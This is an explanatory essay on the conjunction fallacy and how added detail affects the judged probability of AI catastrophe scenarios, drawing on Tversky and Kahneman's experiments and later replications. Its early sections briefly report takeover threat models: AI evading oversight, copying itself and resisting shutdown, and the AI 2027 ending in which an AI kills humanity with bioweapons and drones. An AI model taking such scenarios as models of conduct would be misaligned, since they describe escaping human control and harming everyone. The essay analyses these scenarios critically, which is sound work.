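# Conjunction effects and the judged likelihood of detailed AI catastrophe scenarios

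## What does adding a detail do to the probability of a catastrophe?

The probability that two events both happen cannot exceed the probability of either one, a basic law called the conjunction rule. For example, rain and a gale on Tuesday cannot be more probable than rain on Tuesday. Hardly anyone disputes this in the abstract, but people often break the rule when they judge a concrete story, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave the classic demonstrations, some with professional forecasters as subjects, in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*.

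The conjunction fallacy matters when people argue about the future by telling stories, as they often do about AI catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), an explainer for general readers, sorts the fears into two groups. People might use very powerful AI as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen, or they might lose control of an AI that evades oversight, copies itself and resists shutdown. Researchers often express their worry as "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10 to 20%, calls all such numbers wild guesses.

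Warnings of catastrophe vary widely in detail. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on the social network X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He named no weapon, place or order of events in the post as quoted by VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. *AI 2027*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is full of such details. In one of its endings, quoted by Pinker (2026) in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, an AI called Consensus-1 covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread silently, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

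The *AI 2027* ending gives readers far more to picture and may well convince them more, but it is the less probable of the two on anyone's assumptions. Mid-2030 falls within Hubinger's decade, so every future in which that ending comes true is also one in which AI kills all humans within the decade. But AI could also kill all humans within the decade without that ending coming true.

### The conjunction rule and the chain formula

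The conjunction rule holds because the possible futures in which A and B both happen are a subset of those in which A happens, and a subset cannot be more probable than the set that contains it. Tversky and Kahneman call this general principle the extension rule. It applies whether or not A and B influence each other, and whatever probabilities a person starts from. This makes it useful for unique events such as human extinction, whose correct probability nobody can look up. Probability theory only constrains how one person's probabilities fit together. Whether someone gives extinction by AI one chance in a million or an even chance, they must rate the *AI 2027* ending no more probable than that.

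The rule sets a ceiling and leaves open how far below it the answer lies. For that one needs conditional probability, the probability of an event on the assumption that certain others have happened. For three events the chain formula is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Each event enters at the probability it has once the earlier ones are in place, so some details are nearly free. If a story already has an AI killing everyone, the further information that the AI ran in data centres has a conditional probability close to 1 and takes off almost nothing. The name of the company that built it takes off a good deal more. (Multiplying is the easy part. People who misjudge the conditional probabilities can land far too low as well as too high.)

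Suppose, for illustration, that a writer gives an AI catastrophe a 10% probability and wants to make the danger vivid by choosing a year, a country and a method.

| Description of the event | Probability of the new detail, given everything above it | Probability of the whole description |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | – | 10% |
| … in the writer's chosen year | 0.2 | 2% |
| … starting in the chosen country | 0.5 | 1% |
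| … by the chosen method | 0.1 | 0.1% |

The finished scenario has a probability of one in a thousand, and the 10% is unchanged. Each detail can still be reasonable. A year with a one-in-five chance may be the best single guess available. *AI 2027* described 2027 as the modal (most likely) year, and Pinker notes that the median estimates were "somewhat longer". A forecaster can choose the most likely year, then the most likely country, then the most likely method, and still produce a scenario that almost certainly will not happen.

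### Path and outcome

The 10% and the 0.1% are probabilities of different things. The outcome here is an AI-caused catastrophe, however it comes about. A path is one sequence of events that leads to it. A scenario is a written account of one path, usually with dates, actors and methods.

An outcome happens whenever a path to it does, so the path's probability is a lower limit on the outcome's. A reader who gives the scenario above a probability of one in a thousand must give the outcome at least that. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can "set bounds" on probabilities in this way, but warn against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. The limit is usually very low, and it rises only with further paths that do not overlap with those already counted. Two such paths of 0.1% each give a limit of 0.2%, and it would take a hundred to reach 10%. So an outcome can be fairly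 probable even though each detailed story about it has a probability of only one in a thousand.

The same arithmetic limits how much a critic can lower the probability of the outcome by refuting a story. The reduction depends on how many paths to the outcome share the refuted step. If an expert shows that the scenario in the table cannot happen exactly as written, the probability of the outcome falls from 10% to about 9.9%. If the expert shows that the method cannot work in any year or country, and the method accounted for a tenth of that probability, it falls to about 9.1%, or by less if whoever would have used the method could turn to another. An argument that no AI could ever escape human control would lower it much further, because it would remove every path that runs through loss of control, though the paths in which people use AI as a weapon would remain.

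Pinker puts the heading "Really? Really?" over the quotation from *AI 2027*. His incredulity is sound as a reply to the claim that events will happen exactly that way, with the spray and the drones. But he also sets the story beside an estimate by the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the story and has put the probability that AI will extinguish humanity between one in five and one in three. That estimate covers extinction by any path, so the oddity of one ending lowers it very little. Pinker's essay also makes broader arguments, including some about intelligence and rationality. These are the arguments that could lower Alexander's estimate, because they would apply to many paths at once if they are right.

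### What the writer of a scenario is claiming

One reason people who warn about AI add details, even though details can make a scenario much less probable, is that readers ask for them. VandeHei and Allen thought members of Congress should know about the Anthropic researchers' posts, yet called such vague warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a similar complaint about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they considered the nearest thing to a canonical case for doom. They wrote that the book relies on vague theoretical arguments presented through parables and analogies. Archer (2026) made the request in the title of *So AI Is Going to Kill Us All. How, Exactly?* A sceptic's request for a concrete account of how AI would cause a catastrophe is a mechanism demand.

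It is reasonable to want a detailed scenario. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation can be more valuable than one of 3% to 12% because it is more informative, even though the wider range is more likely to be right. The trouble starts when someone objects to the details. *On thinking about AI risks concretely* gives the example of one person suggesting that AIs could use nanobots to kill everyone, and another giving reasons why that is not very plausible. Whether the objection matters depends on what the first person was claiming.

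If the claim is "this will happen", every detail is part of it, and each detail with a conditional probability below 1 makes it less probable. Probably few writers on AI mean this, but a present-tense story with dates reads as if they do.

More often, the claim is that "something like this will happen". The scenario then stands for a family of paths, and adding a detail doesn't lower the probability as long as the writer would count other versions as hits. A forecaster who meant only "something like *AI 2027*" would still be right if something other than a chemical spray triggered the catastrophe. The probability depends on which details the writer allows to vary. If the year, the weapon and the culprit can all vary, the claim is only that the outcome will happen, which has a probability of 10% in the example. If the writer insists that the catastrophe will come from loss of control rather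 than from a human attack, that detail is part of the claim, and the probability drops to loss of control's share of the 10%. Unless the writer says which details are fixed, readers can't tell what would count against the forecast.

Detail often helps support the claim that "this could happen", which is a claim about feasibility. A reader who doubts that any route to catastrophe exists needs to see only one workable route, laid out step by step. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote the stories in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* to answer the question "But how?". They present the stories as possibilities that people can work to avoid and do not call any of them inevitable. An unlikely detail does not refute a feasibility claim, because the writer never said the detail was likely, but an impossible detail does. A feasible path shows only that the outcome's probability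 is above zero, so a reader needs some further reason to move from "I can see how that might happen" to "that will probably happen".

A proof that nobody can build nanobots would refute both "AI will kill us with nanobots" and "AI could kill us with nanobots", but it would do little to lower the probability of "AI will kill us somehow".

### "And" details and "or" details

The year, the country and the method in the table are all "and" details, because each narrows the event. A detail can do this without the word "and". For example, "a dozen biological weapons in major cities" specifies a number, a kind of weapon and a place. An "or" detail adds another form the event could take, so it makes the description longer without making the event less probable. "AI kills everyone by a pathogen, or by starvation, or in a war" is at least as probable as "AI kills everyone by a pathogen", since it can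 come true in more ways.

When the forms an event can take do not overlap, their probabilities add. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a stranger sitting beside you on a flight. To get the chance that he has no wife, you can add the chance that he never married to the chance that he is divorced or widowed. Listing these forms does not change the probability that he is unmarried.

Estimates of "doom" are hard to compare partly because people count different outcomes as doom. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls the word a catch-all for several paths. It reports Hinton's 10 to 20% estimate for human extinction alongside Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 25% estimate that things go "really, really badly". One person could consistently hold both estimates, because things could go really badly without extinction. Hubinger's figure includes an added detail,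 that extinction happens within ten years, so Hubinger's probability of extinction by AI at any date must be at least as high.

Critch and Tsimerman use both kinds of detail. They start with an "or" list that covers every way AI could be involved in killing all or almost all humans. Either nobody intended to kill, or states, institutions, individuals or an AI itself did. Every such event fits at least one of these five categories. If we count each event only under the first category it fits, the five probabilities add up to the total probability of such an event.

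The stories under the headings, however, are made of "and" details. In the story about unintended killing, language models handle business correspondence by 2026, humanoid robots become commonplace from 2027, and fleets of unionized robots join the workforce as legal persons in 2030. Solar panels then displace farmland, and most of the remaining people starve. Showing that robots will not form unions by 2030 would refute that story but barely change the probability of the category above it, which includes every unintended route.

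Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who estimate probabilities by constructing scenarios will judge a careful plan more likely to succeed than to fail, even when the two are equally probable. Such a plan succeeds in one way, through a run of likely steps, but can fail in many ways, each of them unlikely. For example, a plan with seven steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, has about a 48% chance of succeeding and a 52% chance of failing, yet the chance that it first goes wrong at any particular step is at most 10%. An AI catastrophe could be the success of a plan, if an AI plots against humanity, or the failure of one, if humans try to keep AI under their control for decades. Both plans have many steps, all of which have to work.

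## What did Tversky and Kahneman find about detailed forecasts?

Tversky and Kahneman found that professional forecasters gave a higher probability when asked about a diplomatic crisis and an invasion that might cause it than when asked only about the crisis. But the two events together cannot be more probable than the crisis, which could also happen without an invasion. The forecasts were among dozens of problems that Tversky and Kahneman gave to more than 3,000 people. Most of the other problems were not about world events. Students guessed a stranger's job, physicians ranked symptoms, and gamblers picked sequences of dice rolls. These simpler problems help explain the forecasts because they show which details raise an estimate and which do not.

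Tversky and Kahneman argued that people seldom estimate a probability by listing the ways an event could happen. Instead, they rely on quicker impressions, such as representativeness, which is how well the event fits their picture of the person, situation or process that would produce it. Fit is often a fair guide to probability because common things tend to be typical, but a narrow description can fit well and still cover few cases. In one group of Stanford undergraduates, 68% said it was more representative of a female Stanford student to weigh 124 to 125 pounds than to weigh more than 135. In another group, 78% said that more of these women weighed over 135 pounds than 124 to 125.

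People also judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call availability. In one minute, students listed an average of 6.4 seven-letter words ending in "ing" but only 2.9 with "n" as the sixth letter, even though every seven-letter "ing" word has "n" as its sixth letter. Other students estimated how many of these words would appear in four pages of a novel. Their median estimates were 13.4 for words ending in "ing" and 4.7 for words with "n" as the sixth letter.

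### Details that fit the person

The best-known problem concerns Linda, a fictional 31-year-old woman who is single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. People ranked eight statements about her by probability, including that she is a bank teller, that she is active in the feminist movement, and that she is both.

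Most people ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller, however much statistics they knew:

| Who ranked the statements | Number of people | Share who broke the conjunction rule |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates with no background in statistics | 88 | 89% |
| Graduate and medical students who had taken at least one course | 53 | 90% |
| Doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses | 32 | 85% |

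A companion problem about Bill, an unimaginative man who was good at mathematics, gave similar results. In each group, between 83% and 92% of participants thought Bill was more likely to be an accountant who played jazz for a hobby than to play jazz for a hobby.

To find out how people had judged probability, Tversky and Kahneman asked other students to rank the same statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each group. The average ranks for resemblance and for probability correlated at 0.98, so people seem to have judged probability by resemblance.

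They then tried what they call "increasingly desperate" ways of getting people to obey the rule. They cut the list to the two crucial statements, and 85% of 142 undergraduates still chose the feminist bank teller. They changed the shorter statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is an active feminist, and 57% still rated the longer one higher. They offered students the argument that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, beside the argument that Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller, and 65% found the resemblance more convincing. When they asked which statement people would bet on to win $10, the error rate fell to 56%. Only among graduate students with several statistics courses did a majority obey, and even there 36% did not. (Psychologists dispute how many of these people took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist.)

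The problem combines a description of a person, a statement that fits the description badly, and an added detail that fits it well. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the description and called Linda only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked "feminist bank teller" as less probable than either "feminist" or "bank teller". So a longer statement or the word "and" isn't enough to produce the error, because the added detail also has to match something people already believe about Linda.

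The details of a story also have to fit together for it to seem likely. People thought it likely that Bill was bored by music, yet they judged "Bill is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby" less probable than either half. Details that clash lower the estimate, as they should, so nobody can predict how likely a story will seem by rating each detail separately and combining the ratings.

Knowing the subject did not prevent the error. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 internists (hospital physicians and physicians on a postgraduate course) short case descriptions, such as a woman with a blood clot in the lung after a gall bladder operation. Partial paralysis is very unusual in such a patient, while shortness of breath is typical. On average, 91% of the physicians ranked an unusual symptom together with a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone. In a later discussion, most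 physicians in another group seemed surprised and dismayed to have made the same mistake.

Offering money did not remove the error either. In a gambling problem, students chose a sequence of colours to bet on, winning $25 if it came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence can never appear without the shorter one, so it is the worse bet, but the extra green makes it look more typical of a mostly green die. Of 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose it. In another group, however, 76% accepted a written argument explaining the logic for the shorter sequence over an argument from resemblance.

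A sports forecast followed the same pattern. In October 1980, a few months after Björn Borg won his fifth Wimbledon title, 93 people considered what would happen if he reached the 1981 final. 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. Winning the match fit their picture of a great champion better than losing a set did, so adding the win made the outcome seem more likely.

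### Details that supply a cause

A detail can also raise an estimate by explaining the event, even if it matches nothing in the description. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a Mr F., chosen at random from a representative sample of adult men in British Columbia. Nothing suggested that Mr F. was old, but 58% judged him more likely to have had at least one heart attack and be over 55 than to have had at least one heart attack.

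They then removed the link between age and illness by making the age that of an unrelated man, Mr G. Students compared "Mr F. has had one or more heart attacks" with the same statement plus the claim that Mr G. was over 55. The separate probabilities of the two facts were the same as before, but the error rate fell to 29%. About half of the errors seem to have depended on the connection between the facts. The other half need another explanation, and Tversky and Kahneman allow that some people may average the two probabilities.

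Averaging cannot explain the answers to a problem about Peter, a college runner whose best mile that season was 4:06. Of 96 students, 76% thought Peter was more likely to run the second half-mile in under 1:55 and finish in under 4 minutes than to do one of these things. The combination was ranked above both of its parts by 48% of the students, but an average of two numbers is never higher than both. The two details support each other, since a fast second half would explain a sub-four-minute mile, and a sub-four-minute mile makes a fast second half easier to believe.

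The example closest to a catastrophe story is about a crime. John P. is a meek, somewhat secretive married man of 42 who has an import-export company and often travels abroad. He was once convicted of smuggling precious stones and metals, including uranium, and is now under police investigation. Two groups of students ranked possible conclusions of the investigation. One group's list included the conclusion that Mr P. killed one of his employees, and the other group's version added that he did it "to prevent him from talking to the police".

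The killing with a motive ranked higher on average than the killing without one. Half of the students who read the motive ranked the killing above drug addiction, compared with 23% of those who did not read it. But Mr P. could also have killed an employee in self-defence or for revenge, and the version with the motive excludes those cases.

After trying other problems of the same type, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that mentioning a cause or motive tends to raise the judged probability of an act when three conditions hold:

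- The motive offers a reasonable explanation of the act.
- The motive seems fairly likely in itself.
- The motive is not obvious, in the sense that people would not immediately think of it when they heard about the act.

Mr P.'s motive meets all three conditions. A smuggler might well have employees who know too much, and silencing one would explain a murder, but few people would think of this if told only that a mild-mannered businessman had killed somebody. An outlandish motive would fail the second condition, and an obvious one would add little because people would already have taken it into account.

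### The forecasts

In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia to estimate the probability of several events in 1983. Half judged a massive flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people. The other half judged an earthquake in California that caused a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people. Any such flood in California would also be a flood in North America, but the students gave the earthquake version a higher probability (3.1%) than the general one (2.2%).

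The participants in the second part of the study were 115 people at the Second International Congress on Forecasting, held in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts in industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations some time in 1983. Another estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The first group's estimate was 0.14% and the second's was 0.47%, although the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone.

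The forecasters also considered a 30% drop in American oil consumption, either alone or together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Estimate for the outcome alone | Estimate for the cause and the outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood in North America that drowns more than 1,000 | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% | 1.4 |
| Suspension of US–Soviet relations | Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% | 3.4 |
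| 30% fall in US oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% | 1.6 |

All of these figures are geometric means. The geometric mean of three estimates is the cube root of their product. It suits estimates that range over several orders of magnitude, as these could, because the answer scale ran from "less than .01%" to "50% or more". If three people answer 0.01%, 1% and 25%, the ordinary mean is 8.7%, which mostly reflects the one high answer, while the geometric mean is about 0.6%.

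Separate groups judged the two versions in each case, so the study does not show that any one forecaster held contradictory beliefs. Tversky and Kahneman therefore call the result a conjunction error and keep the word "fallacy" for errors made by people who compare the two statements directly. The differences between the groups were statistically significant for all three events.

The study used separate groups, which makes it more relevant to published forecasts. Tversky and Kahneman point out that real-life problems do not usually come as direct comparisons. Someone reading a scenario does not see the bare outcome next to it to compare. Training may not help such readers much. In the Linda problem, people with advanced training in statistics did better than beginners only when the relation between the two statements was very obvious. When different people judged the different versions,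 those with advanced training and beginners gave similar answers.

The oil effect was smaller than the Polish one. Tversky and Kahneman suggest this was because a large fall in oil consumption already makes people think of a rise in prices, as we would expect from the third condition on motives. But they offer this explanation as speculation, and with so few published items, it is hard to tell whether some other feature of the events caused the difference.

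The figures also don't show which estimate was wrong. Forecasters who read only about a break in relations may have answered too low because they didn't think of Poland, or those who read about Poland may have answered too high because they found the story so convincing. Either mistake, or a mixture, could produce 0.14% and 0.47%. Tversky and Kahneman allow for both when they say that people overestimate representative or available events "and/or" underestimate less representative ones. They call the earthquake in the flood problem a "reminder", and a reminder of a real danger can improve an estimate. Similarly, when a reader finds a detailed story of AI catastrophe more probable than they had thought any AI catastrophe to be, the story may have misled them or shown them a possibility they had overlooked.

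The figures do set a minimum for the size of the mistake. To make the two Polish estimates consistent, the lower would have to rise, the higher fall, or both, by a combined factor of at least 3.4. At that minimum, a break in relations would be only as probable as an invasion and a break together, which makes sense only if relations could not break down without an invasion. If an invasion accounted for half of the probability of a break, an estimate of 0.47% for the two together would imply 0.94% for the break, nearly seven times the other group's estimate.

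Tversky and Kahneman designed the problems to elicit conjunction errors, and they say the results do not provide an unbiased estimate of how common such errors are outside the laboratory. The forecasts also concerned events that people thought very unlikely. An added cause that raises an estimate from 0.14% to 0.47% might have much less effect on one that is already 10% or 20%, as many published estimates of AI catastrophe are.

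### Why a cause raises the estimate

Tversky and Kahneman attribute the forecasts to a confusion between two probabilities. It is easier to ask how likely relations are to break down if the Soviet Union invades Poland than how likely it is that both will happen. The answer to the first question is a conditional probability, which can be quite high even if an invasion is very unlikely. They propose that it acts as an anchor, a starting number that biases people's final answers towards it even when they do not mean to use it.

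Suppose a forecaster gives an invasion a 1% chance in the coming year and thinks that relations would have a 30% chance of breaking down after an invasion. The probability of both is 0.3%. But the story draws attention to the 30%, because the forecaster pictures the invasion and then asks what would follow. If the forecaster therefore answers 1%, that estimate is more than three times too high, though it may still feel cautious.

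Some evidence for this comes from another version of the heart-attack question. Students estimated what percentage of the men in a survey were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Those who broke the conjunction rule gave an average of 45%. A separate group estimated what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, and gave 59%. If the rule-breakers had all misread the question as a conditional one, their average should have been close to 59%. Their lower average could mean that the conditional probability pulled their answers up without replacing them, or that only some of them misread the question.

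The anchoring account explains why causes are so effective at making a detailed forecast seem likely. In a good causal story, each event is likely given the one before it. Each step can therefore be persuasive even though the whole story is very unlikely, because its first event probably won't happen.

### What scenarios are good and bad for

Tversky and Kahneman's advice on scenarios follows from these results, but they still think scenarios can usefully stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. In one of their examples, a plausible story of how somebody other than the defendant might have killed the victim may convince a jury that there is reasonable doubt. The defence does not have to show that the story is true.

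Tversky and Kahneman warn against using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities, partly because of these experiments. They call the method "especially vulnerable to conjunction errors". A detailed scenario of representative, causally linked events can seem more probable than only some of those events. They think this contributes to both the appeal of scenarios and the "illusory insight" that scenarios often provide.

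Tversky and Kahneman describe how a writer can exploit the effect, knowingly or not. A lawyer who does not know the motive for a crime, or how the criminal carried it out, can fill the gaps with guesses. This makes the case more coherent and may make it more convincing, although each guess can only lower its probability. A political analyst can do the same by adding plausible causes and typical consequences. They quote Pooh-Bah, a character in Gilbert and Sullivan's *The Mikado*, who defends such additions as lending "artistic verisimilitude to an otherwise bald and unconvincing narrative".

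The experiments also weaken another legitimate use of scenarios, setting a lower limit on the probability of an outcome. If a reader gives a story of AI catastrophe a 3% chance, that estimate may itself be a product of good storytelling. Tversky and Kahneman warn against assuming even that people will judge the outcome at least as likely as the story. If a reader judges it less likely, at least one of the two estimates has to change, but the conjunction rule doesn't determine which.

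### Insurance against terrorism

Ten years later, Johnson, Hershey, Meszaros and colleagues (1993) found a similar pattern in the prices people put on insurance. In *Framing, probability distortions, and insurance decisions*, they asked people to make hypothetical insurance purchases, and the participants' choices broke basic laws of probability and value.

Eric Johnson, the first author, later reported in *Rediscovering Risk* (2004) that people would pay an average of $14.12 for $100,000 of life insurance against terrorism on a flight to London, and $12.13 for the same amount of cover against death from any cause. The broader policy pays out whenever the terrorism policy does, and in other cases too. A special dread of terrorism cannot justify the difference, since the family of a passenger killed by terrorists would receive $100,000 under either policy.

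The gap was wider for hospital insurance. People offered $89.10 for a policy covering hospital stays caused by disease and $69.55 for one covering stays caused by accidents, but only $41.53 for one covering stays for any reason. Johnson attributes the flight result to memory, since even in 1993 acts of terrorism came to mind much more easily than the full range of ways to die. The hospital result may have a similar explanation, because "for any reason" gives people nothing in particular to picture. Craig Fox, a decision researcher, notes in *The Impact of Extreme Events in Decisions Under Uncertainty* that people in the same study also offered more for cover against "any disease or accident" than for cover "for any reason". The words "disease or accident" list possible causes of a hospital stay but barely narrow the cover, if at all.

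After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Fox described how a nervous passenger might add the details unprompted. The passenger notices that the man in the next seat looks like one of the hijackers, then imagines that he could have hidden a ceramic knife in his bag. Each added detail makes the scene more like a real hijacking, so it feels more likely, but its probability can only fall. Fox did not test this illustration, though in the insurance study a single word was enough to raise the price.

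The flight result adds to the forecasting study because people named a sum of money instead of a probability, so the result is harder to attribute to a misunderstanding of the word "probable". But they never had to pay, and $1.99 is a modest difference. Johnson and colleagues cite examples from real insurance markets that suggest people show the same biases when they buy actual policies.

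## Is the conjunction fallacy a real error or a misreading of the question?

People who rank "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" may be giving a sensible answer to a question the experimenters did not mean to ask. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) argued in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* that this explains much of the supposed fallacy. Their main evidence concerns the word "probable", which in everyday speech can also mean plausible, credible or supported by evidence.

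### What people take the question to mean

Listeners normally assume that a speaker tells them only what is relevant, a convention described by the philosopher Paul Grice. The Linda problem opens by saying that Linda studied philosophy and joined protests. These facts are irrelevant to anyone who applies the conjunction rule, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig and Gigerenzer argued that people therefore look for a meaning of "probable" that makes the description relevant, such as "plausible".

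In one study, 18 students in Munich answered the Linda problem, and 15 of them broke the conjunction rule. The students then had to explain the German word for probability to an imaginary participant who did not know it. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who broke the rule gave no mathematical paraphrase. The most common paraphrase was "possibility". But the students paraphrased the word after answering the problem, so some may have been describing how they had judged Linda rather than how they had first understood the question.

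In another experiment, students first rated how good an example Linda was of a bank teller, a feminist and a feminist bank teller. Because they had already used the description for these ratings, they presumably took the later question about probability to mean something different. The error rate fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who thought aloud. However, not all the students who avoided the error had discovered the conjunction rule. Of the 16 thinking aloud who ranked the feminist bank teller last, five mentioned that one group contains the other, while seven thought that nobody would be both.

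People may also read "bank teller", next to "feminist bank teller", as "bank teller and not a feminist". Neither group then contains the other, so either could be more probable. In the studies that Hertwig and Gigerenzer review, an estimated 20% to 50% of people do this. In one of them, by Dulany and Hilton, 32 of 61 people broke the conjunction rule, but only 16 of those 32 had understood "bank teller" to include feminists.

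Tversky and Kahneman anticipated the objection that people read "A" as "A and not B". At the end of their medical questionnaire, they asked the physicians whether they had taken each symptom to be the patient's only one or one among others. Of the 62 who answered, 60 said one among others, yet most of the physicians had broken the conjunction rule. Later experimenters listed "A and not B" as a separate option, so that nobody had a reason to read "A" that way. According to *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012), such tests and betting experiments usually reduce the error rate to between 10% and 50%.

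Another way to remove the contrast is to show each group only one of the statements. Undergraduates who saw only "bank teller" gave it an average rank of 4.4, and those who saw only "feminist bank teller" gave it 3.3, where 1 is the most probable. Undergraduates who saw both statements gave them the same average ranks as these separate groups did. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that the word "probable" is just as ambiguous when people see one statement.

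The dice bet uses neither "probable" nor "and", yet most students chose the longer sequence of colours over the shorter one it contains. Almost as many did so with imaginary money (62%) as with real money. Hertwig and Gigerenzer note that students may still have misread the bet, as the psychologist Macdonald had suggested. If students thought that only the number of each colour counted, in any order, the longer option would be the better bet, because two greens and four reds in six rolls have a probability of 8.2%, against 4.1% for one green and four reds in five rolls.

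Tversky and Kahneman also think that players ignored the order, but they think this happened because players compared the share of greens in each sequence with the share of green faces on the die. We cannot tell from the bets alone whether players misunderstood the rules or judged by resemblance. However, most people in another group accepted the written argument for the shorter sequence, so people can probably follow the rules when someone explains them.

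### Counting people

Conjunction errors fall sharply when the question asks for a number of people instead of a percentage. When Tversky and Kahneman asked the heart-attack question in percentages, 65% of 147 students gave a higher figure for men over 55 with a past heart attack than for all men with one. When the survey covered 100 men and the questions asked "how many", only 25% of 117 students made this mistake. The rate fell to 11% among students who also estimated the number of men over 55 before estimating how many men met both conditions.

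Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people who think of individual cases can easily see that one group lies inside the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer think the main reason is that "how many" has only one meaning. When they asked 20 students to paraphrase "frequency", 54 of the 55 answers referred to numbers, and none of the students broke the conjunction rule.

They then tried to separate the two explanations. When students estimated how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, feminists or both, 13% broke the rule. When the question still asked "how many" but described only Linda, without saying how many women resembled her, 16% did. When it described 200 women but asked for the probability that one of them, picked by chance, was a bank teller, 67% did.

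This favours Hertwig and Gigerenzer but doesn't settle the dispute. The last version changed the word but also shifted attention from a group to one woman, and "how many of these women" may make people picture a group even without a total. Some of the original difference between probabilities and counts had nothing to do with either explanation, because the standard Linda problem asks people to rank statements, and people break the rule about 30 percentage points more often when they rank than when they estimate.

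### The adversarial collaboration

In these counting experiments, the same people estimated both numbers. Kahneman and Tversky later had separate groups estimate each number, and the average for "bank tellers and active feminists" was again higher than the average for "bank tellers". *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes how the dispute then turned to the word "and". Hertwig pointed out that "and" can add groups together, as in "We invited friends and colleagues to the party". In a study in Munich, Hertwig's students estimated that 1,000 women like Linda would include 132 bank tellers and 337 "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

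Kahneman accepted that "and" can be ambiguous but doubted that this explained the result. He and Hertwig agreed to run experiments together, with Mellers as arbiter, in what they called an adversarial collaboration. Hertwig proposed the clumsy phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", which is hard to read as the two groups combined. He predicted that this wording would eliminate the effect, while Kahneman predicted that the effect would remain.

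Each student read about Linda and estimated how many of 100 people like her fitted one of the descriptions. In the first experiment, students also estimated the number of high school teachers. Hertwig proposed a second experiment with no extra category. Kahneman proposed a third with five extra categories, which students had to rank before they gave numbers.

| Description | One extra category | No extra category | Five extra categories |
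|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first and third experiments, and Hertwig's in the second. The first experiment also included "feminist bank tellers", a phrase with no "and" to misread, and its average was still well above that for bank tellers (32.3 versus 24.6).

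Hertwig conceded that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the effect. Kahneman conceded that the experiments had found conditions in which people do not rely on representativeness, and called the second result "a complete surprise". Both agreed that an extra category makes people compare, and that comparison makes the effect more likely. Kahneman suggested that people who see a single description think about its wording more carefully. Hertwig noted that the five extra categories had lowered the estimate for bank tellers and hardly changed the one for "and are", so an experimenter could make the effect come and go by choosing what else to ask. (The students in those two experiments also came from different universities.)

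Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the study with 1,032 people online. They used no extra categories, the condition in which Hertwig's wording had worked, but this time it did not. The average estimate was 9.9 for bank tellers, 18.8 with "and" and 19.6 with "and are". The result counts against the ambiguity of "and" as an explanation. It also casts doubt on Kahneman's suggestion that careful reading removes the effect.

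But the replication found no effect in the study's other story, about James, a college dropout from a bohemian family. People estimated that 18.4 of 100 people like James were Republicans, and that about 15 were both Republicans and artists, with either wording. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that James did not seem enough like an artist. On average, people estimated that 36 of 100 people like James were artists and 58 of 100 people like Linda were feminists. The results for James had also varied between designs in the original experiments.

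### Representativeness, averaging or noise

Psychologists who accept that people make the error still disagree about its cause. If the cause is representativeness, the size of the error should depend on how much the added detail makes the category fit the person better. *Typicality and reasoning fallacies* (Shafir, Smith and Osherson, 1990) tested this with 14 descriptions of people. One group of students rated how typical each person was of various categories, and another rated how likely the person was to belong to them. One description was of Jack, who took a job straight after high school and often talks on a CB radio. Students gave him a 17% chance of being a birdwatcher, but a 27% chance of being a truck driver who watches birds.

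Across 28 comparisons, the change in typicality and the change in judged probability had a correlation of 0.83. Probability also fell when an added detail lowered typicality. For example, Ralph, who graduated at the top of the class, seemed both less typical and less probable as a lawyer who was president of a local labour union than as a lawyer.

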